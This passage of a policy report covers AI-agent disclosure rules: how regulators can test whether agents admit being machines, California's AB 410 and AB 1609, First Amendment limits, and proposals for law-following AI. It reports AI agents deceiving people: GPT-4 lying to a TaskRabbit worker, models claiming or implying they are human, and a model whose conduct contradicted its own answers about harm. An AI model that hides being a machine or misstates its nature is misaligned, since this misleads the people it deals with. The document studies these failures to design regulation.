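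The regulator must decide in advance whether an evasive answer counts as a failure. It would under the Commission's guidelines, under which the system should disclose whenever someone asks, but it might not under Washington's companion-chatbot law, which will prohibit express claims to be human. Software can do the first round of grading, but a person should read every apparent failure before the regulator relies on it. In *RealityTest*, human annotators agreed with 88% of the automated grader's findings that a model had claimed to be human.

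**Number of trials.** Suppose an agent fails to disclose in a proportion *p* of trials, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it passes all *n* trials is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it is even lower at higher rates. Zero failures in 300 trials is therefore consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 1%. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of trials approximates this upper limit.

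| Trials, all passed | Highest failure rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) | Chance of catching an agent that fails 1% of the time | Chance of catching an agent that fails 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 26% | 3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | More than 99.9% | 95% |

Even zero failures in 300 trials may be too little evidence for an agent that talks to many people. If 10,000 customers asked the agent whether it was human, a 1% failure rate would mean 100 failures to disclose. Larger tests are practical for text agents, since *RealityTest* collected 60,000 answers from a model in about 50 minutes. Telephone agents take longer to test because 300 three-minute calls would occupy one line for 15 hours.

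The calculation fails if the trials are not independent. When *RealityTest* repeated the same question in the same scenario five times, most text models gave the same kind of answer all five times in 70% to 90% of cases. A regulator that asked 60 questions five times each would have 300 answers, but if the repeats always agreed, they would be worth only 60 trials. A result with no failures would then be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 5%. Asking 300 different questions once each, across languages and situations, would be better.

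If the agent fails some trials, the regulator can estimate its failure rate. Three failures in 300 independent trials suggest a rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. This uncertainty matters when an authority uses the test to estimate how many customers the agent deceived, but it matters less when a single undisclosed conversation breaks the law, because one recorded failure may be enough to prove a violation.

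A test result applies only to the version of the agent tested. In *RealityTest*, GPT-4o disclosed in 13% of cases and the newer GPT-5.1 in 86%, so changing the model behind an agent could greatly raise or lower how often it discloses. Changing the system prompt could do the same, and the regulator would need to repeat the test after either change.

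## Writing a rule that binds agents and survives in court

Testing an agent for disclosure helps a regulator only if a law requires the agent to disclose. In 2025 California legislators tried to write a broad disclosure requirement, AB 410, that would have applied regardless of anyone's intent. The bill's history shows the choices that anyone drafting such a rule has to make.

### How AB 410 changed and stalled

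Assembly Member Lori Wilson introduced AB 410 in February 2025. The first version required a person using a bot online to disclose it, including when someone asked. In March, Wilson rewrote the bill to require the bot itself to disclose that it was a bot before any interaction, answer truthfully when asked, and not try to mislead anyone about its identity.

Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, objected that the bill's definition of a bot seemed to treat AI as a kind of person. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Wilson agreed to move the duties from the bot to the person using it. She also limited the bill to bots that communicate autonomously and that a reasonable person could mistake for a human, which excluded cartoon characters in video games. Another amendment let the Attorney General and local government lawyers seek injunctions and $1,000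 per violation.

The last version, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), defined a bot as an account or application whose posts are substantially all "outputs of generative artificial intelligence". As a side effect, it would have excluded spam accounts that repeat a script, even though the BOT Act covers them.

The Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to 2 in June. By July, when the California Senate Judiciary Committee considered it, Microsoft supported it and the committee knew of no opposition. The Senate Appropriations Committee then placed it on the suspense file, which holds bills that may cost the state money, and shelved it on 29 August. The committee had warned of potentially significant court costs in its analysis, but the bill's published history includes no reason for the decision and no later action. The two-year session has since ended.

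A narrower law, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026, revived part of the idea (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026). Businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not represent that a customer-service chatbot is human, and they must disclose that it is a chatbot if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. The law should take effect on 1 January 2027. It would cover Sophie, the travel company's agent, if the company were large enough, but not the hatchback owner, a political campaign or a small kitchen company.

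| Drafter's choice | AB 410, last version | AB 1609 |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | None required | None required |
| Conversations covered | Any, if the bot communicates autonomously and could pass for human | Customer service and support, including for prospective customers |
| Who owes the duty | The person using the bot | Businesses with revenue above $500 million |
| Disclosure of the principal | No | No |
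| Who may sue | Public lawyers | Public prosecutors |
| Penalty | $1,000 per violation | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 for each later violation |

### Intent or a strict duty

A strict duty removes the need to prove the user's intent or knowledge, which defeats most prosecutions when the agent made up the lie. Under AB 410, for example, a prosecutor would not have had to show that the user wanted the agent to pass for human or knew that it had.

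The objection to AB 410 is that it required users to "ensure" that the bot answered truthfully, which nobody can do with current models. Even the best text model in *RealityTest* failed to disclose about 8% of the time when asked directly. If 500 customers asked a trader's agent whether it was human and it failed to disclose at that rate, the trader would have committed 40 violations and owed $40,000, even after buying the most reliable product available.

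A drafter could set a different standard for each duty. Strict liability is fair for an opening message or banner, which the Assembly committee notes is simple to program because it appears before the customer has typed anything. For later answers, which the model generates during the conversation, the law could require reasonable care, shown by testing the agent and fixing the failures. A company that never tested its agent would still be liable.

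### Every conversation or only sales and votes

AB 410's supporters argued that bots now mislead people in many settings besides shops and elections. The BOT Act did not cover the undisclosed bot accounts on r/ChangeMyView, for example, but AB 410 might have. A general duty to disclose is also easier to program, because the agent doesn't have to determine whether a conversation is commercial.

Oakland Privacy agreed with the BOT Act's focus on deception for money or votes. One of its members had built a bot that posted on Twitter whenever a Bay Area council's agenda mentioned surveillance technology, and the group expected whistleblowers to use bots too. It also stressed that anonymity protects people who might lose their jobs or face harassment for what they write.

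This objection is weaker than it looks because a notice that an account is automated does not reveal who runs it, though it may make readers take the account less seriously. Suppose a nurse has an AI agent describe unsafe conditions at her hospital in its own words, so that her employer cannot recognise her style. AB 410 would probably not apply if she read and posted each message herself, but if the agent posted and replied unsupervised, she would have to label her complaint as the work of a bot.

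California has since favoured narrow laws. SB 1050, for example, would require advertisers to disclose when a performer is an invented character generated by AI. Unlike New York's law, it would also cover audio-only advertisements (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). The bill was awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September.

### User, deployer or developer

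The Assembly committee wrote that liability should fall on those who "develop and deploy" bots, but the amended text bound only the person using one. It is reasonable to start with that person, because they choose whom the agent contacts, give it instructions and usually profit from the result.

However, a developer can fix the problem for every customer at once. Tests showed that one sentence in a model's instructions could stop most disclosure, and only the developer can train the model to ignore that sentence. The EU puts the duty on the provider for a similar reason, but leaves a gap when a deployer removes the notice. Developers can object that they never see most deployers' instructions and cannot control an open model after someone downloads it.

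Dividing the duty between developer and deployer would close the EU's gap. The developer would have to supply an agent that discloses by default and resists instructions to stop, and the deployer would have to leave disclosure on. In Sophie's case, the travel company would be liable for telling her to pose as a human, and the developer for selling an agent that obeyed. A private user who changed nothing, such as the hatchback owner, would not be penalized. The developer's duty would do little about open models, so the deployer's duty would have to cover those.

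### The machine alone or also its principal

Neither California text requires an agent to name its principal. Under AB 410, the restaurant that unknowingly holds a table for a reseller would learn from the notice only that a bot had made the booking. California's older rule on automated calls, however, requires the live human who introduces the call to give the name, address and telephone number of any business the call represents.

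The argument against requiring agents to name their principals is that it would end anonymous speech through agents. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign literature, ruling for a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A law that made every agent name its principal would apply to someone who distributed the same leaflets through an AI agent.

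The other side most needs the principal's name when it is about to rely on the principal's promise. A drafter could therefore require the name only before a contract, booking or payment, and otherwise accept an agent identifier that a court can trace.

### Who may sue

AB 410 and AB 1609 both leave enforcement to government lawyers. By contrast, the California Legislature's *Companion Chatbots* lets a person sue if they suffer "injury in fact" because of a violation. Private suits would add to the few cases that government lawyers can bring, but some would be over trivial faults. Requiring actual injury filters out some of those suits, and recent constitutional rulings give drafters another reason to include the requirement.

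### What the First Amendment protects

Xavier Alvarez, an elected member of a California water board, falsely introduced himself as a holder of the Medal of Honor, a lie Congress had made a crime. In *United States v. Alvarez*, six justices voted to strike the law down. Four held that a statement does not lose constitutional protection just because it is false, but accepted that the government may punish lies told to commit fraud or obtain something of value. The other two applied a more lenient test and observed that laws against lying usually require some specific harm.

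A law that punished any claim by an agent to be human, even in idle conversation, would resemble the one struck down in *Alvarez*. A ban limited to claims that obtain money, labour or access would be much safer in court. It could still have covered GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker, because the lie obtained the worker's labour.

A disclosure duty raises a separate problem because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. The test is lenient for commercial speech. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require disclosure of purely factual, uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. A rule requiring the statement "This is an automated agent" in a sales chat should pass.

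Courts are much stricter when a law compels non-commercial speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a transparency law for this reason. Under that test, the state must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Drafters may find more support in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). The Supreme Court rejected a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of past donations had reached charities, but said a state could require them to disclose that they were professionals. A bot notice similarly discloses the speaker's status without changing the rest of the message.

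Courts are still working out how these tests apply to AI companies. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a district court refused to block a California law on disclosing training data, and that the state has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision. That law concerns how companies make their models, so a victory for California would help defend a bot law only indirectly.

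### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) told the Assembly committee that a duty covering all bots, not just malicious or deceptive ones, served no significant interest and violated the First Amendment. Some chatbots only deliver answers people wrote in advance, and EFF argued that humans also code the more sophisticated ones.

The committee replied that nobody writes a language model's sentences or can reliably predict them. It relied on Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a challenge to Texas and Florida laws restricting how social media companies moderate posts. The majority indicated that the First Amendment protects platforms' editorial choices, including those they carry out by algorithm. Barrett agreed where an algorithm applies a human's choice, but doubted that the protection extends to cases where a company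 lets a language model decide what to remove. She wrote that technology "may attenuate the connection" between what an AI does and a human's right to speak.

Barrett's remarks are weak support for a bot law because she was only one justice, raising a question about content moderation. The committee also quoted Eugene Volokh and his co-authors, who write that AI programs have no self to express. But in the same article they lean towards protecting AI output, largely because its users have rights to speak and to read.

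The committee's reply is also in tension with how courts assign liability. If courts treat an agent's words as the deployer's own when a customer sues, the deployer will ask why the same words aren't its own when the state regulates them. The state can answer that people are often responsible for harm from things that express nothing, such as a falling sign, but it would be safer not to depend on this argument.

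The state's better argument is that a bot notice is short and true, applies whatever the bot's opinions, and leaves the bot free to say everything else. People need the notice because they often cannot recognise an AI by themselves. EFF's best response is that this need is stronger in some settings than in others, and the experiments on notices support it. A notice changed what customers bought but did not noticeably weaken political messages. The constitutional test is most lenient for sales, while in politics the state would have to prove that its rule is necessary.

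### The rulings on election deepfakes

Christopher Kohls makes satirical videos, including one in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocks her own candidacy. California's governor signed two laws on election deepfakes on 17 September 2024. Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes, according to their page on the case, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). One of the laws, AB 2839, prohibited deceptive audio and video likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. On 29 August 2025, the day AB 410 stalled, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found AB 2839 unconstitutional in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

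The judge accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and cited the fake Biden robocall. The law failed because of how legislators had drafted it:

- It covered deepfakes that harmed a candidate but not ones that helped, which discriminated between viewpoints.
- Satirists had to add a disclaimer so large that it could fill the screen, which the judge said "would kill the joke".
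- Almost anyone who received a deepfake could sue, even over a repost, and without having suffered any harm.
- Nobody could reliably tell what was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's prospects.

A bot law can avoid most of these faults with a brief notice, a clear trigger and a right to sue limited to people the deception harmed. It avoids the viewpoint problem if the duty applies regardless of what the bot says. But limiting a law to election messages, as the BOT Act partly does, singles out a topic, which the judge treated as a reason for strict scrutiny. Narrowing the law to satisfy EFF may therefore create a different constitutional problem, though limiting it to commerce is safer than limiting it to politics.

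The judge suggested that an election rule cover only demonstrable falsehoods about the time, place or manner of voting, or false speech that actually causes voter interference or intimidation. Such a rule would cover an agent that phones people with the wrong polling date, whether or not it disclosed that it was a machine.

The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that the same judge also struck it down. According to Kohls's lawyers, he relied on section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. California appealed, and both sides filed briefs in early 2026. Unless the Ninth Circuit disagrees, a state that ordered platforms to remove undisclosed bots would face the same obstacle. AB 410 gave platforms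 a duty only when they used bots themselves.

### Federal preemption

A state rule that satisfies the First Amendment can still fail if Congress overrides it, which lawyers call preemption. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also set a deadline of 11 March 2026 for the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and for the FTC to explain when federal law might preempt them. Baker Botts points out that an executive order cannot preempt state law by itself; only Congress or a federal court can, so state chatbot laws remain enforceable in the meantime.

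The White House has also pressed state legislators directly. On 12 February 2026 it wrote to Utah's legislature that a proposed AI Transparency Act was "an unfixable bill". Baker Botts describes this as the first known case of the White House pressing a state legislator on AI policy. The executive order exempts child-safety protections, which should protect much of the law on companion chatbots, but a general bot law that mainly protects adults could not rely on that exemption.

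Congress has so far declined to act. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026.

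The wording of any federal law would determine which state rules survived. A clause overriding state "AI laws" would probably override a statute like AB 410, which applied only to generative AI, but might leave in place fraud and consumer-protection laws that apply to everyone. Maine's disclosure rule could be more durable because it is not limited to AI and works through the state's ordinary law on unfair practices.

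### Agents that refuse to break the law

The last version of AB 410 gave the duty to a human and left that person to control the agent. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* to give legal duties to the agent itself and require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders. They would apply this in high-stakes settings such as government, and to core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They see it as a complement to human liability, most useful where that liability is weak, for example because officials have immunity.

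Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary, because current models can read and reason about statutes. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal for law-following AI borrows from the law of agency, under which a human agent must obey the law whatever the principal wants. If a fraudster tells an employee to pose as the finance director, the employee can refuse, and may go to prison for agreeing. The threat of prison doesn't deter software, so its designers would have to build in the refusal.

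The March version of AB 410 also put duties on the bot, but Wilson removed them after Oakland Privacy complained about personhood. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that duties for agents would be a significant change, and they compare it with the invention of corporate personhood, which would probably not ease Oakland Privacy's concern.

Under the proposal, an agent would check before impersonating someone whether a human who did the same thing would break the law. It would refuse to email the accounts clerk as the finance director, but could sign Maria's messages with her consent. The proposal would help most in cases like that of the careful solar installer, where criminal law had nobody to punish, because a law-following agent would not have sent the false email.

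Such an agent would also inherit every gap in the law. It could probably still introduce itself to New York landlords as Anna, the invented nurse. Before selling the hatchback, it would have to find out which state's disclosure law protected the buyer.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) identifies two deeper difficulties. First, concepts such as intent do not transfer easily to AI, yet false personation usually depends on purpose. An agent that a user asks to open an email account in a rival's name may have no way to learn what the account is for. Second, some acts that are harmless when a human does them become harmful at an AI's speed and scale. Each of Desai and Riedl's 200,000 posts might be lawful alone, so an agent that checked them one at a time could publish them all.

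Laws can also be invalid. An agent built to obey AB 2839 would have refused to make Kohls's video during the 15 days the law was in force before a judge blocked it. A human satirist could publish anyway and challenge the law in court. The focus on core constitutional and criminal law would prevent such refusals, since AB 2839 relied on civil suits, but it would also leave out most bot-disclosure laws, which are civil too.

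A model can know the law and still not obey it. In the replayed GitHub test, Mythos 5's conduct often contradicted its answers about harm. Anyone who runs an open model can also train it to stop refusing. The *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) call the technology only "plausibly desirable".

A legislature could start with a small part of the proposal by requiring developers to train agents not to impersonate real people without consent, falsely claim an office or employer, or deny being machines in order to obtain something of value. Regulators can test each refusal with the methods they would use for disclosure, and the developer would be responsible if an agent failed.
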